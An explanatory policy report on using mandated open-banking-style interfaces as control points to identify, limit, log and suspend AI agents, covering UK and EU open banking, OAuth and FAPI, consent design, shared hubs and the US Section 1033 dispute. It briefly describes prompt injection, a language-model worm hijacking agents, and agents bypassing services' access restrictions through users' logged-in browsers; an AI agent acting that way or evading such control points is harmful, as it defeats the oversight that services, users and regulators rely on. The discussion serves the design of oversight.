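# Mandated interoperability standards as a means of overseeing AI agents

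## Background: open banking, AI agents and the case for a control point

Open banking means that, with a customer's consent, a bank shares their account data with outside firms and sometimes lets those firms start payments. Banks do this voluntarily in some countries, but the law requires it in others, including the United Kingdom and the member states of the European Union. By 2024, some 95 jurisdictions had a voluntary or mandatory policy framework for open banking, according to *Opening doors to open finance*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Eroglu, Cornelli and colleagues (2026).

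AI agents may give this arrangement a second use. An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that takes actions such as calling online services or buying goods to reach a goal someone has set. If agents had to enter online services through a known interface, whoever controlled that interface could in principle identify each agent, limit what it did, record its actions and shut it out. An interface that makes this possible is a control point. It is unclear whether a law modelled on open banking could create control points at shops, airlines and social networks, and whether they would keep working. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that AI governance needs shared technical standards as well as laws, cites open banking as a precedent in which mandatory interfaces allowed innovation while preserving regulatory oversight. It supports this claim only by citing the EU directive,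 which sets out what lawmakers required but is rather poor evidence of what supervisors could then see or stop.

### The interface and the reasons for imposing it

An application programming interface, or API, is a documented way for one program to send requests to another. For example, a budgeting app might use a bank's API to show a customer last month's spending. The bank publishes the format for requests, which must include the account, the dates and proof of permission. The app sends a request in that format, and the bank's computer checks it and returns either the transactions or a refusal, without anyone opening a web page. Making a payment requires a different request.

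Before banks offered APIs, apps obtained customer data by screen scraping. The customer gave the app an online banking password, and the app logged in as the customer and copied what it needed from pages made for people. A bank may be unable to tell the app's visits from the customer's, and the password gives the app access to far more than it needs. Eroglu and colleagues write that APIs let firms share data in a secure and auditable way while the bank keeps control over authentication (checking who is asking), monitoring and access. These features are already most of what an overseer of AI agents would ask for, but in open banking they were a security benefit of a policy with other aims.

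In August 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that the older and larger banks did not have to compete hard enough for customers. Only 3% of personal customers and 4% of business customers changed bank in any year, although a personal customer in Great Britain could save £92 a year on average by switching. The CMA therefore required banks to introduce open banking by early 2018, so that people could manage accounts at several banks through one app and compare products against their own needs. When the CMA issued the final order in 2017, it promised in *Open Banking revolution moves closer* that people would have greater control over their money.

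*The many shades of open banking* (Colangelo and Khandelwal, 2025) compares governments' reasons for adopting open banking. In the EU and the UK the main reason was competition, in Australia it was the consumer's right to decide who holds their data, and in the United States it was protection against fraud. The paper also counts the replacement of screen scraping as a gain in privacy and security, but none of these reasons is the oversight of software as such.

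The history of open banking affects how useful it is as a precedent for overseeing AI agents. Figures on open banking mostly count users, requests and new firms, which does not show whether anyone could have caught a bad request. The legal duties also fall heavily on banks, because lawmakers feared that banks would shut out their rivals. The law therefore created a control point but made it hard for banks to refuse access there. Anyone who wants to use the same control point to restrain AI agents faces that problem too.

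### Governing an agent from outside

Most research on safe agents tries to change the agent itself, for instance by training it to follow its user's instructions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that this leaves a gap, because agents from many developers will deal with one another and with people and firms that had no part in training them. The paper proposes "agent infrastructure", meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how agents affect their surroundings. It compares this to road safety, where traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras supplement driver training and affect all drivers, well trained or not.

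A chatbot deals only with its user, whereas an agent acts directly on the world, for example by placing an order on a flight-booking site that other people run. Whoever governs that interaction can therefore limit the harm an agent does by restricting what it can interact with, without inspecting the model or trusting its developer. Chan and colleagues call interactions a "leverage point" for this reason.

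This seems right, but it depends on the interaction passing through a point where somebody can recognise it. A permitted interaction can also be harmful, since an agent can make a ruinous purchase through an interface that works properly.

The part of their proposal closest to open banking is the agent channel, which separates agent traffic from other traffic at an online service. A channel could be an API or protocol meant for agents, or something lower in the network, such as a reserved block of internet addresses. Similar separation is already common. Payment companies isolate the systems that handle card data, some hospitals keep different kinds of medical data on separate networks, and a home router offers guests a network with fewer privileges.

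Once agent traffic is separate from human traffic, a service can more easily count what agents do, ask each one for an identifier, and apply rules to agents alone, for example on handling sensitive data or reversing a mistaken order. It can also suspend agents without locking out its human customers. Chan and colleagues describe a language-model worm, a malicious text or image that hijacks one agent and spreads through it to others. A service under such an attack could close the agent channel and leave the website running. A separate channel may also be safer for the agent, because an API has fewer places than a web page where an attacker can hide a prompt injection, an instruction that the agent obeys as though its user had written it. An API can still carry such instructions.

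Chan and colleagues acknowledge that if few agents use the channel, monitoring will miss incidents and a suspension will not reach every agent. They are less concerned about ordinary software ending up in the channel, since the rules there would apply to it as well. To attract agents, they suggest offering a simpler interface, faster responses, and higher request limits than a service sets on its pages for humans.

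That suggestion relied on agents being clumsy with pages made for people, as they were in early 2025. The paper warned that this could soon change and that encouraging the use of channels might be time-sensitive. Agents have since improved. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that take over a browser in which the user is already logged in and reach much of the web content that the user can. A channel can still be faster and more reliable, but an agent often no longer needs one to complete its task. This makes it harder to rely on convenience alone and strengthens the case for some kind of obligation.

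*Infrastructure for AI Agents* catalogues proposals and research questions but does not report a trial of an agent channel. Open banking is useful here because it is a large working system in which outside software connects through a dedicated channel, subject to rules and a regulator's supervision.

### Access duties and use duties

The term "mandatory APIs" covers two obligations that people often treat as one. An access duty requires a service to offer an interface to qualifying outsiders, while a use duty requires those outsiders to access the service only through that interface.

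An access duty requires a bank to offer an API but does not stop firms from reaching customer data in other ways. If a budgeting app may still log in with the customer's password, even an excellent API carries only the requests of firms that choose to use it, and a firm with something to hide has good reason not to. An overseer who needs to know about every firm therefore also needs a use duty, which requires all firms to go through the API.

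The EU's new Payment Services Regulation contains both an access duty and a use duty. Under the agreed text, the Council of the European Union's *Provisional agreement resulting from interinstitutional negotiations* (2026), banks must provide a dedicated interface that performs at least as well as their own online banking and gives outside firms at least the same account information, except sensitive payment data. Article 45 requires the outside firms to access payment account data "exclusively via the dedicated interface". According to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026), the Council adopted the text as its first-reading position on 29 October 2026, by 27 votes to 0. The regulation's measures will take effect in stages between 18 and 21 months after publication (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, *Ue*, 2026), so the use duty has not yet operated in practice.

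A regulator may exempt a bank from the duty to build the dedicated interface, and outside firms may "exceptionally" use another safe and efficient one. Where a firm has only the bank's customer pages to work with, the text requires it to identify itself to the bank, log the data it accesses and give the logs to the regulator on request. The law therefore requires identification and records even without an API, which is the usual way of getting them.

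The harder problem for AI agents is whom a use duty would bind. Article 45 binds two kinds of payment firm, both of which are supervised by a regulator and have a business to lose. An agent may come from a large company, but it may also be free software that someone runs on a laptop at home, using their own password. It isn't obvious that the second case involves a "third-party provider", the usual open banking term for an authorised outside firm. A legal duty also doesn't physically stop an agent from operating the pages made for people. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2025) recommends having agents use those pages to get interoperability while regulators catch up.

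Many services have tried to impose something like a use duty through their own terms, without a law. Pattison and colleagues list Amazon, WhatsApp and the *New York Times* among those whose terms restrict automated access, and describe an arms race in which workarounds soon follow each technical defence. Their paper openly argues for the users of agents, and its account of the conflict draws partly on press reports and lawsuits, but the pattern is believable. Such terms forbid one route without guaranteeing another, and an agent provider with no permitted way in gains little by identifying itself. Pairing a use duty with an access duty changes that incentive, because the service must admit agents that qualify, and in return those agents must use the permitted route and identify themselves. A use duty alone would let the service keep out whomever it liked.

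### Four overseers

"Oversight" could mean oversight by any of four parties, and they want different things from a control point.

The user is the person or firm on whose behalf the agent acts. Users want services to let their agent in, and Pattison and colleagues start from the principle that someone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to do so through an agent. Users also want to keep the agent within its instructions, see what it did and stop it. The EU payments text gives bank customers a modest version of this through a dashboard that shows which firm has access to which account, for what purpose, and the dates it accessed the account. Customers can withdraw access at any time for free.

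The service, meaning the bank, shop or platform on which the agent acts, wants to know when a visitor is an agent and who is behind it. Pattison and colleagues concede that without this information, an agent with a valid password looks the same as a malicious bot. Services worry about fraud and load, and some platforms told the same researchers that an agent answering one query can generate twenty times the traffic of a person. But a service may also want to protect its advertising or favour its own agent, and a control point would serve those purposes equally well. The EU text addresses this by letting a bank refuse an outside firm only for documented reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access, and by requiring it to report each refusal to the regulator immediately.

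The agent provider, the company or person that operates or offers the agent, wants services to admit its agent predictably. A responsible provider also wants to learn what happened after its agent acted. Chan and colleagues point out that a provider does not see the effects of harmful code or text that its agent passes to someone else's agent. If an agent runs on a private computer, there may be no company monitoring it, and the service it contacts may be the only party able to notice trouble.

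Regulators need to see activity across many services. They want totals that show how much agents do and where, and enough detail to trace an incident to someone accountable. The EU text requires banks to give the authorities data on outside firms' access to accounts. A regulator of AI agents might also want the power to have an agent suspended everywhere at once, which no single bank can do.

These aims conflict because the records that help a regulator trace an agent also expose its user's habits. For services that people may use anonymously, Pattison and colleagues suggest that an agent should be able to show that someone has authorised it without identifying that person. This would improve the user's privacy and satisfy many services, but an investigator would have more work to do to identify the user.

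### What a control point has to do

Five tests follow from all this, and they are demanding ones.

Coverage is the share of relevant agent activity that passes through the control point. How much coverage is enough depends on what the control point is for. If 95 of every 100 agent requests pass through the interface, a regulator can get good statistics from it, but it is a poor barrier if the other five come from the people it was meant to stop.

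A service needs to know which agent sent a request, not just which company. Even then, it still has to check whether the user gave permission. Identification can also fail, either by accepting an impostor or by rejecting a legitimate agent. A service that faces consequences only for accepting impostors will tend to reject legitimate agents.

Records are usable if somebody can reconstruct from them what the agent did, under whose authority and with what result. A log showing that a program read an account at 14:02 is little help in settling a dispute about why it then moved the money. The people who need the logs must also be able to get them while the information still matters, and nobody else should have access.

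Revocation, the withdrawal of a permission before it expires, must be fast enough to keep up with software. The EU text requires a bank to tell the outside firm "without undue delay" that a customer has withdrawn access. Even if that notice seems prompt to a person, an agent may be able to place many orders before it arrives. Revocation also does not undo the agent's earlier requests.

Mandated standards also impose costs on services, agent providers and, in the end, users. Australia's open-banking regime was the first stage of a right to data across the whole economy, and an independent review for the Treasury found that compliance costs had run well above the original estimates. Colangelo and Khandelwal recount that the government paused the extension to telecommunications and later announced a reset of the scheme.

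## How an open-banking interface admits, limits and records an outside firm

Suppose a small UK firm has built a budgeting app and wants to show a customer last month's spending. The regulator, a directory operator and the customer's bank must each accept the firm before it can ask for any data, and then the customer must agree. Each sees a different part of the process and keeps a different record.

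### From the regulator's register to the bank

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises UK firms that read account data or start payments. Each role needs its own permission, so a firm that only shows people their spending needs only permission to read. The FCA can reject a firm's application. If it accepts, it lists the firm and its permissions on the FCA Register, which later checks rely on. The FCA assesses the company, and the requests its app later sends do not pass through the FCA.

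The firm then enrols in the participant directory, a machine-readable register of the firms that may use the interface. Eroglu and colleagues recount that the UK required its nine largest banks to fund a common API standard and a central directory. A body called Open Banking maintains both. When a firm enrols, Open Banking asks a director or the company secretary to confirm that the firm's contacts may act for it, checks those people's identities and looks up the firm's permissions on the FCA Register. This can take a few weeks.

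The firm creates a "software statement" for its app in the directory. The statement includes the trading name that banks will show to customers, the app's role, and the web address to which a bank may return a customer after login. The firm cannot edit most of the statement afterwards. Open Banking also describes, in its guide to the directory, an optional "On Behalf Of" field for cases where another business deals with the customer as the authorised firm's agent. The bank can then show the customer both names.

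The directory identifies individual apps, not just companies. But all of an app's customers share one entry, and no field records whether a person, a fixed script or a language model decides what the app requests.

The app also needs digital certificates, in which a trusted issuer vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular holder. The firm keeps one half of the key secret and publishes the other, so a bank can check that it is dealing with the real holder. The app uses one certificate to identify itself when it connects and another to sign messages. Some of Open Banking's certificates name both the firm and the software statement. Firms can also use certificates issued under the EU's electronic identity rules. After Brexit, UK banks had to accept an alternative as well, provided that it carried the firm's FCA reference number (Open Banking, 2020).

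A certificate can remain valid after the permission behind it has ended, so the system works only if banks check whether an app is still in good standing. Open Banking's *Directory 2.0 Technical Overview v1.7* (2024) gives them four ways to do this. A bank can ask the certificate's issuer, download a list of cancelled certificates, look for the app's key in a public store, or query the directory. A single directory query can show whether the app is active and whether its owner still has UK permission to start payments.

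Finally, the firm registers the app with every bank whose customers it wants to serve. It obtains a copy of the app's software statement signed by Open Banking, which the directory produces only while both the firm and the app are active. The app submits this copy to the bank, which issues the app an identifier. This is the bank's first chance to refuse the app, although a mandate to offer access leaves it few grounds to do so.

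### A token in place of a password

The app now has an identity, but it still needs permission to see anyone's account. It gets that permission through OAuth, a standard that lets users give a program limited access to their account on another service without sharing their password.

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes several problems with sharing passwords. The outside app has to store the customer's password, often in readable form, so a break-in at the app exposes everything the password protects. The customer also cannot revoke one app's access without revoking every app's, because doing so requires changing the password.

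OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a string of characters that represents specific permissions for a limited period. OAuth defines four roles. In this example, the customer owns the data, the app requests it, one bank server issues tokens and another holds the accounts. The two servers can be the same machine.

In the relevant version, the app sends the customer's browser to the bank, where the customer logs in, so the app never sees the password. Once the customer agrees, the bank sends the browser back to the app with a short code. The app then contacts the bank directly, proves its own identity and exchanges the code for an access token. This extra step keeps the token out of the browser, where other software might read it. Somebody who steals only the code would still have to impersonate the app to get a token.

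An access token may last only minutes or hours, but the bank can also issue a refresh token, which the app exchanges for new access tokens without asking the customer to log in again. A customer who approves the budgeting app may therefore still be sharing data months later without having thought about it since.

### What the customer agrees to

OAuth describes permissions through scopes, and the UK scopes are broad, with one for reading accounts, one for payments and one for confirming that funds are available. Open Banking notes in its interface standard that OAuth scopes offer no standard way to express details such as a payment's amount and date. The UK system therefore records these details in a separate consent, and the bank ties each access token to one customer and one consent.

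According to Open Banking's *Account and Transaction API Profile*, an app that wants to read a customer's account data first sends the bank a list of the permissions it claims the customer has given, the range of dates it wants to see and, optionally, an expiry date. The token it uses at this point identifies only the app. The bank rejects an empty or self-contradictory list. Otherwise, it stores the claim and returns a reference number.

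The permissions are fairly fine-grained. An app can ask for balances without transactions, or for money going out but not money coming in. It can ask for basic transactions, or for detailed ones that include the merchant and the other party's account. It needs a further permission to see the full card number, and even then the bank may mask most of the digits.

When the customer logs in to the bank, the bank shows them the permissions the app has claimed. The customer chooses which accounts to include but must accept or reject the permissions as a whole. Someone willing to share balances but not merchants' names has to refuse the app or find one that asks for less. The bank is not allowed to change the terms either. If the app sets no expiry date, the consent can run indefinitely, and even adding a date may count as altering the customer's consent.

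This arrangement stops a bank from talking customers out of using a rival. It also lets the app decide how much to ask for, even though the consent is meant to limit the app. An overseer of AI agents might well want the customer or the service to be able to narrow a request.

The process also depends on a person being available. Nordic APIs' *Can AI Agents Work With Open Finance?* identifies the EU requirement to reauthorise account access every 180 days as a difficulty for agents meant to work alone. An agent could prepare a consent, but the customer would still have to log in and approve it. Open Banking lets the customer do this on a separate device, such as a phone, while the app waits. A bank may also contract with an outside firm to check the customer's identity, and it then relies on the firm's confirmation that the right person was there.

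### Tying the token to its holder

Anyone who holds a basic OAuth token can use it, which is a serious weakness when the token gives access to a bank account. FAPI, a stricter version of OAuth from the OpenID Foundation, a standards organisation, ties each token to a key that only the rightful app holds, so a thief who copies the token but not the key cannot use it.

*FAPI 2.0 Security Profile* (Fett, Tonge and Heenan, 2025) allows two ways of doing this. The bank can link the token to the certificate the app connects with, and accept the token only over a connection that uses that certificate. Alternatively, the app can use its private key to sign a new proof for each request. FAPI 2.0 also removes choices that ordinary OAuth leaves open. It forbids apps from collecting the customer's password and exchanging it for a token, which Hardt's specification allows highly trusted apps to do. The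 code that passes through the browser must expire within 60 seconds and works only once. The app must also send the details of its request straight to the bank, so that nobody can alter them in the browser.

The UK still uses the final version of FAPI 2.0's predecessor, FAPI 1 Advanced. According to Open Banking's *Security Profiles*, its technical committee chose it by vote for version 4 of the standard. Like FAPI 2.0, it ties tokens to their holders, but only through certificates.

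A formal analysis proved mathematically that FAPI 2.0's main login flows meet their security goals against a defined set of attackers, although some gaps remain. The signed proof sent with each request does not cover the request's body, so a powerful attacker who intercepted a request might replay it with a different payment amount. Certificates or signed requests can prevent this. An attacker may also trick a customer into approving access that ends up in the attacker's session, and Fett and colleagues acknowledge that no current technology completely prevents this if the bank's reply leaks.

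More important for AI agents, all of these attackers are outsiders who steal, forge or redirect something. FAPI can establish that a request came from the registered app under a valid token, but it does not protect against foolish or dishonest requests from the app itself.

FAPI 2.0 also covers only apps that can keep a credential secret, because its working group knew of no way to make other apps equally secure. If a developer gave away an agent with the same secret key in every copy, the agent would not qualify, since any user could extract the key. Software on a personal device can qualify if that copy has its own secret, so cryptography alone doesn't exclude an agent run on a home laptop. In UK open banking, the main obstacle for such an agent would be the lack of an authorised firm to vouch for it.

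### The request, the refusal and the record

Once the app has a token, it asks the bank which accounts the customer has shared, then requests the transactions on one of them. FAPI 2.0 requires the bank's server to check on each request that the token is genuine and has not expired or been withdrawn, that it covers the data requested, and that the app presenting it is the one it was issued to.

When a bank refuses a request under Open Banking's standard, the error code shows why. Code 401 means that the token is missing, invalid or expired. A bank can expire a token early if it suspects fraud. Code 403 means that the app has a token but has requested something the token doesn't cover, such as an account that the customer did not select. Code 429 means that the app has sent too many requests. Each bank sets its own limit and must publish its fair-use policy. The standard gives the example of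 an app that repeatedly checks a payment's status to imitate live updates, and an AI agent stuck in a loop would produce much the same pattern of requests.

Payments have a further safeguard against repetition. The app attaches a unique key to each order, and for 24 hours the bank must treat any repeat with that key as the same order. A retry after a lost connection therefore doesn't cause a second payment. If the app changes the order but reuses the key, the bank must not act on the change and may treat it as fraud. The safeguard doesn't prevent a duplicate payment when an agent mistakenly places a second order with a new key.

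The bank knows less about whether the customer is present. UK rules inherited from the EU restrict how often an app may fetch data while the customer is away, normally to four times a day. The bank judges whether the customer is present by whether the app has included the customer's internet address in the request. The standard states that banks will have to rely on the app's assertion. This is a weak signal even for budgeting apps, and it is weaker for an agent, because the user may have opened the app once and left the agent working.

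Every response from the bank, including a refusal, carries a tracking number that the two firms can later use to match their records of the exchange. The app can supply the number or let the bank create one. Some messages also carry a digital signature over their contents, which gives the recipient evidence of who sent the message and what it contained. Such evidence is difficult to preserve from an encrypted connection alone. The UK standard requires signatures only for certain requests. The OpenID Foundation has since published *FAPI 2.0 Message Signing* (Tonge, Fett and Heenan, 2025), a general method for signing requests and responses.

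The standard provides the information needed for a good log but leaves archiving to each bank, according to its legal and regulatory obligations. A bank that keeps everything could show which app read which account, when, and under what consent, but not the purpose of the request or what happened to the data afterwards. The app may pass the data on, and Open Banking expressly allows firms to act as brokers for others. Unless the broker fills in the "On Behalf Of" field, the bank may have no record of the business the broker is acting for.

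### Direct connections and shared hubs

The budgeting app and the bank exchange data directly. Eroglu and colleagues call this architecture decentralised and give the EU and Brazil as examples. In a centralised architecture, such as those of India and Türkiye, a single entity or common infrastructure handles key functions for everyone, which might include the directory, identity checks or the switching of data between firms. Firms can join such a system more easily, but everyone then depends on the shared part.

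This division hides important differences. In the UK, requests travel directly, but the directory of participants is central. According to *Open Finance Oversight and Supervision* (Dias, Mazer and Jeník, 2026), every open-finance scheme has such a directory. It is more useful for an overseer to know which functions are shared and who runs them.

Industry runs the directory in the UK and Brazil. In Australia the competition authority runs it and accredits the firms that receive data. In Chile the financial regulator does both. A regulator that runs the directory can keep a firm out without asking an industry body to act, but it still doesn't see individual requests.

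A shared hub for connections puts its operator in the path of the requests. In Türkiye, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, the operator is an implementation body, an organisation set up to run the system. Azerbaijan's central bank runs the hub itself, so the regulator is in the path there. The Emirates' hub generates the records of requests centrally. Brazil, where more than 700 institutions take part, has to assemble such records from both ends of each connection. Its implementation body, Open Finance Brasil, removes the duplicates and gives the central bank remote access. Combining the records works only if all the institutions label and time them in the same way.

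An intermediary cannot always read the data it relays. India's intermediaries, known as account aggregators, manage the customer's consent and relay data from the bank to the firm that asked for it. They are "data-blind" by design, because the bank encrypts the data so that only the receiving firm can open it. An aggregator can see who wants what kind of data, for what purpose and over what period, but it cannot read the balances or transactions. It could therefore refuse to relay a request that lacked consent, but could not notice that a bank had sent too much or that the contents looked suspicious.

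For AI agents this looks like an attractive compromise, since an intermediary could count and stop requests without keeping a record of everyone's spending. It would be less useful to an investigator who needed to know what an agent had read.

Any hub also needs its own overseer. Dias and colleagues found that most frameworks do not explicitly place implementation bodies under a financial regulator. Brazil's central bank can impose duties on Open Finance Brasil through the firms that take part, but it cannot penalise the body itself. A regulator that runs the infrastructure avoids that gap but takes on the cost, and possibly legal liability if the directory leaks data or a fault delays requests.

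### Where the power to refuse lies

In the UK system, the regulator, the FCA, decides which firms may connect to banks and in what role. Its decision takes effect at every bank through the directory and the certificates. The FCA can bar a firm from reading accounts altogether, but it cannot block a single suspicious request.

Banks hold most of the power over live traffic. They check the customer's login, issue the tokens, set the request limits and can refuse any request that goes beyond what the customer agreed to. They also hold the most detailed records. The rules protect rivals by leaving banks little discretion over whom to admit and what customers may agree to. A mandate for shops or social networks would probably need similar restraints.

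Customers' main power is consent, since the app gets no token for their accounts until they agree. They also select which accounts to share, but the app chooses the permissions, and customers take no part in individual requests after approval.

An AI agent inside the budgeting app would use the app's name, certificate and token, so the bank could not refuse the agent without also refusing the app.

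## What open-banking mandates achieved in different countries

Governments differ in how hard they push banks to join open banking. Eroglu and colleagues sort countries into three groups. In the first, which includes the UK and the EU, the law requires banks to share data and outside firms to register with a supervisor. In the second, which includes Singapore and Hong Kong, authorities publish technical guidance and let banks decide whether to share data. The third group has no specific rules, and firms negotiate access among themselves, as they have mostly done in the United States.

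This variety gives anyone considering a mandate for AI agents some idea of whether a legal duty is what gets outside firms to use an interface. Comparing countries is hard, though, because they count different things.

### Seven systems and their usage

Outside firms made 24 billion successful requests to the UK's nine largest banks in 2025, 27% more than the year before, according to Joachim, a data scientist at Open Banking. Payments rose 57% to 351 million. The interfaces handled the extra traffic well, with an average response time of 324 milliseconds. Availability stayed above 99.5% every month when Open Banking gave more weight to the busy parts of the system, but fell below 99.5% in four months when it counted all parts equally. Firms that relied on rarely used functions may therefore have had less reliable access than others.

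Open banking reached a large scale in the United States without an enforceable mandate. Financial Data Exchange (2026), the industry body behind the main North American standard, counts more than 114 million customer accounts connected through interfaces that follow that standard.

| Country | Legal duty and enforcer | Who writes the standard | Reading or payments | Who pays for access | Recent figure |
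|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Competition order on the nine largest banks, and payments law for the others; CMA and FCA | Open Banking | Both | The nine banks fund the standard and directory | Joachim: 16.5 million connections, December 2025 |
| EU | Payments directive covering banks with online payment accounts; national regulators | Several industry groups | Both | Banks, which may not charge for the access the law requires | Eroglu and colleagues: over 4,500 outside firms, UK included, December 2024 |
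| Brazil | Central bank rules binding the largest institutions; central bank | Industry body under the central bank | Both | Participating institutions | Eroglu and colleagues: 55 requests per user a month, March 2025 |
| India | Banks join voluntarily, but those that receive data must also share it; Reserve Bank | A subsidiary of the Reserve Bank | Reading | Usually the firm receiving the data | Eroglu and colleagues: 12% of surveyed smartphone users knew of account aggregators |
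| Australia | Consumer Data Right legislation; competition and privacy authorities | A government standards body | Reading | Banks | Eroglu and colleagues: 374 million requests, December 2025 |
| South Korea | Shared network set up at the regulator's urging; financial regulator | The clearing institute that runs the network | Both | Outside firms | Eroglu and colleagues: 36 million subscribers, December 2023 |
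| US | Federal rule that a court has blocked the regulator from enforcing | Industry body | Mostly reading | Private contracts decide | Financial Data Exchange: over 114 million connected accounts, April 2026 |

Each figure in the last column measures something different. A UK "connection" links a user to one bank brand, so someone who shares accounts at two brands counts as two connections. Korea's 36 million subscribers equal nearly 70% of the population, but the total probably includes people who subscribed through several institutions. They had registered 194 million accounts, more than five per subscriber. For Brazil, Eroglu and colleagues chart active consents, and one person can give several. For India, they chart linked accounts and estimate the number of requests by multiplying new consents by ten.

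Some individual figures are also ambiguous. The same paper describes Brazil's 55 monthly requests both as use "per capita" and as requests per user, which would be very different rates if only part of the population takes part. The American figure is unclear too. Financial Data Exchange's *114 Million Reasons to Keep Moving Forward on Industry-Led Standard for Secure Data Sharing* (2025) reported roughly 114 million "customer connections", up from 76 million a year earlier. The organisation's 2026 statement gives the same number, but for "customer accounts". It probably reused the earlier number, since otherwise rapid growth would have stopped abruptly.

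The number of data requests is a poor guide to how many people share data. The UK total is about 29 requests a month per resident and Australia's is 13, which would suggest that Australians use open banking almost half as much as Britons do. But a 2024 review for the Australian Banking Association found that only 0.31% of bank customers had an active data-sharing arrangement at the end of 2023. Usage may have grown a lot in the two years between that figure and the request totals. A small number of apps can also produce many requests by checking accounts automatically, and the Australian total may include requests for public product details, which involve no customer.

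A regulator could receive a high request count from a mandated interface and still not know what share of AI agents' traffic the interface carries, because that also depends on how much traffic goes elsewhere.

### Common standards, payments and customer demand

The UK and the EU began with similar aims but treated the technical standard differently. The UK made its nine largest banks fund a single standard. The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) required banks to let outside firms read accounts and start payments, but did not prescribe one API. Industry groups wrote several, including the Berlin Group's standard and France's STET. An outside firm that wants to serve the whole EU must therefore handle different standards, as well as differences in how banks apply the same standard.

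Eroglu and colleagues conclude that mandating well-defined standards is a prerequisite for open finance at scale, and credit the UK's approach with lowering the cost of connecting to banks. That effect is plausible, but the evidence they cite for it dates from 2017, the year before the UK system opened. Türkiye is a better example, because incompatible private practices made it hard for firms there to connect before regulation, and a national standard with shared infrastructure then eased the rollout. In the United States, a voluntary standard connected many accounts, which counts against calling a mandate a prerequisite. The Kansas City Fed's *Open Banking*, a research briefing, nevertheless lists a lack of standardisation among the obstacles still limiting wider use there.

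The EU is now replacing PSD2's access rules with the new Payment Services Regulation. The European Commission proposed the change in 2023 after finding that outside firms still faced poor interfaces and unjustified obstacles. The regulation addresses those complaints with rules on interface quality and refusals. The Commission decided against imposing a single API standard, so firms will probably still have to work with several. The duties have not yet taken effect, so there are no results to report.

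A second EU proposal, on Financial Data Access, would extend real-time sharing to a much wider range of financial data. Some proposals in the negotiations would exclude certain large technology companies from receiving it. The underlying concern, as Eroglu and colleagues explain, is that PSD2 makes banks hand data to technology companies, which have no equivalent duty to share their own. A mandate covering AI agents would raise the same concern if it opened every shop to the agents of a few large firms and imposed no duty on those firms in return.

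Payments seem to be part of the reason for Brazil's heavy use of open finance. The central bank's instant-payment system, Pix, was already popular when open finance arrived, and Eroglu and colleagues suggest that the number of requests may be high because open finance is easy to combine with such widespread services. They also note that reading data alone tends to attract a small group of financially savvy customers, whereas systems that can start payments grow faster. UK trends fit this pattern, with Joachim finding that payment-related requests grew by 53% in 2025 and requests to read accounts by 24%, although reading still made up about four-fifths of the total. Recurring transfers between customers' own accounts nearly doubled.

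Korea had a head start because many people there already used personal finance apps and digital payments, so open banking improved something familiar. In Australia, the Consumer Data Right began with read-only access and set demanding rules for banks and for the firms receiving data. Most of the costs came before there were many users. Strict rules alone don't explain the low uptake, since Australians could also do less with the interface once they were connected.

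Surveys show that a legal right achieves little if people don't know or care about it. In India, CGAP, a research group on financial inclusion, surveyed about 2,000 smartphone users. Only 12% were familiar with the country's account aggregators, and 20% were willing to share financial data. Among loan applicants, 10% reported using an aggregator. In another CGAP survey, in Brazil, 27% said they would share data if it might bring them better loan terms or higher credit limits.

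Eroglu and colleagues contrast open banking with general legal rights to move one's data between companies, which few people use because the process is complicated. Open banking does better because it works in the background of a service the customer already wants. An interface for AI agents would have the same advantage, because most users would never need to know it existed. Agent providers, for the most part, would decide whether to use it.

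### Section 1033 in the United States

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, gives consumers a right to electronic information about their financial products. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) was responsible for turning this right into detailed rules, which it began work on in 2016 and finished in October 2024.

The final rule covered credit cards and the accounts people use for everyday electronic payments. Banks had to build interfaces that outside firms could access for free. They also had to share enough information for a firm to start a payment, although the rule left the payment itself to existing law. Outside firms had to get the customer's authorisation and accept limits on how they handled the data. Banks with more than $250 billion in assets were to comply first, by 1 April 2026.

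Banking groups sued within hours of the rule's release. After the change of administration, the CFPB asked a federal court in Kentucky on 30 May 2025 to strike down its own rule (Poindexter and Quamme, 2025, *Open Banking Is On Ice As CFPB Seeks To Toss Its Own Rule*). The Financial Technology Association, a trade group for outside firms, took over the rule's defence.

The CFPB soon changed course again. It asked the court to pause the case and said it would rewrite the rule through "an accelerated rulemaking process", according to Open Banking Expo's *CFPB proposes substantial revisions to open banking rule*. In August 2025 it reopened four issues, according to its page *Personal financial data rights*: who may act as a consumer's representative, whether banks may charge fees, the risks to security, and the risks to privacy.

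Who counts as a representative matters for AI agents because, if the CFPB chose a narrow definition, a user might have a right to the data but no right to send an agent to fetch it.

On 29 October 2025 the Kentucky court suspended the compliance dates and barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule while the agency reconsidered it. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026), the court found that the agency had probably exceeded its powers and had been "arbitrary and capricious", the legal phrase for acting without adequate reasons. For a time the CFPB seemed likely to issue a replacement without first inviting comments. Cooley's *Reports Suggest CFPB Plans Full Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking for Open Banking Rewrite* describes reports that it has returned to the slower procedure of inviting comments first.

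The CFPB sent its new proposal to the White House for review in early August 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) notes that the contents were still secret. Earlier reports suggested that banks would have to answer a certain number of requests for free and could charge for the rest. The review was still under way in October, according to *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands* (2026), a guide from Bloom Credit, which sells data-sharing services. An appeals court had paused the challenges to the Kentucky order in March, so the next step depends on the agency.

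The 2024 rule therefore remains law, but no compliance deadline is in effect and no federal agency is enforcing it. Consumer Finance Monitor suggests that state officials might try to enforce it, because the order restrains only the CFPB. That looks difficult while the compliance dates are suspended. New York lawmakers have introduced bills for a state version that would cover more financial products as well as small businesses, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The bills were in committee as of October.

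### JPMorgan's access fees

In July 2025, while the federal rule was in doubt, the country's largest bank, JPMorgan, told data aggregators that it intended to charge them for access. Aggregators, such as Plaid, connect many apps to many banks. The first price list could have cost Plaid $300 million a year, according to CNBC figures cited in EMARKETER's *JPMorgan's data-sharing deal with Plaid legitimizes fee model*.

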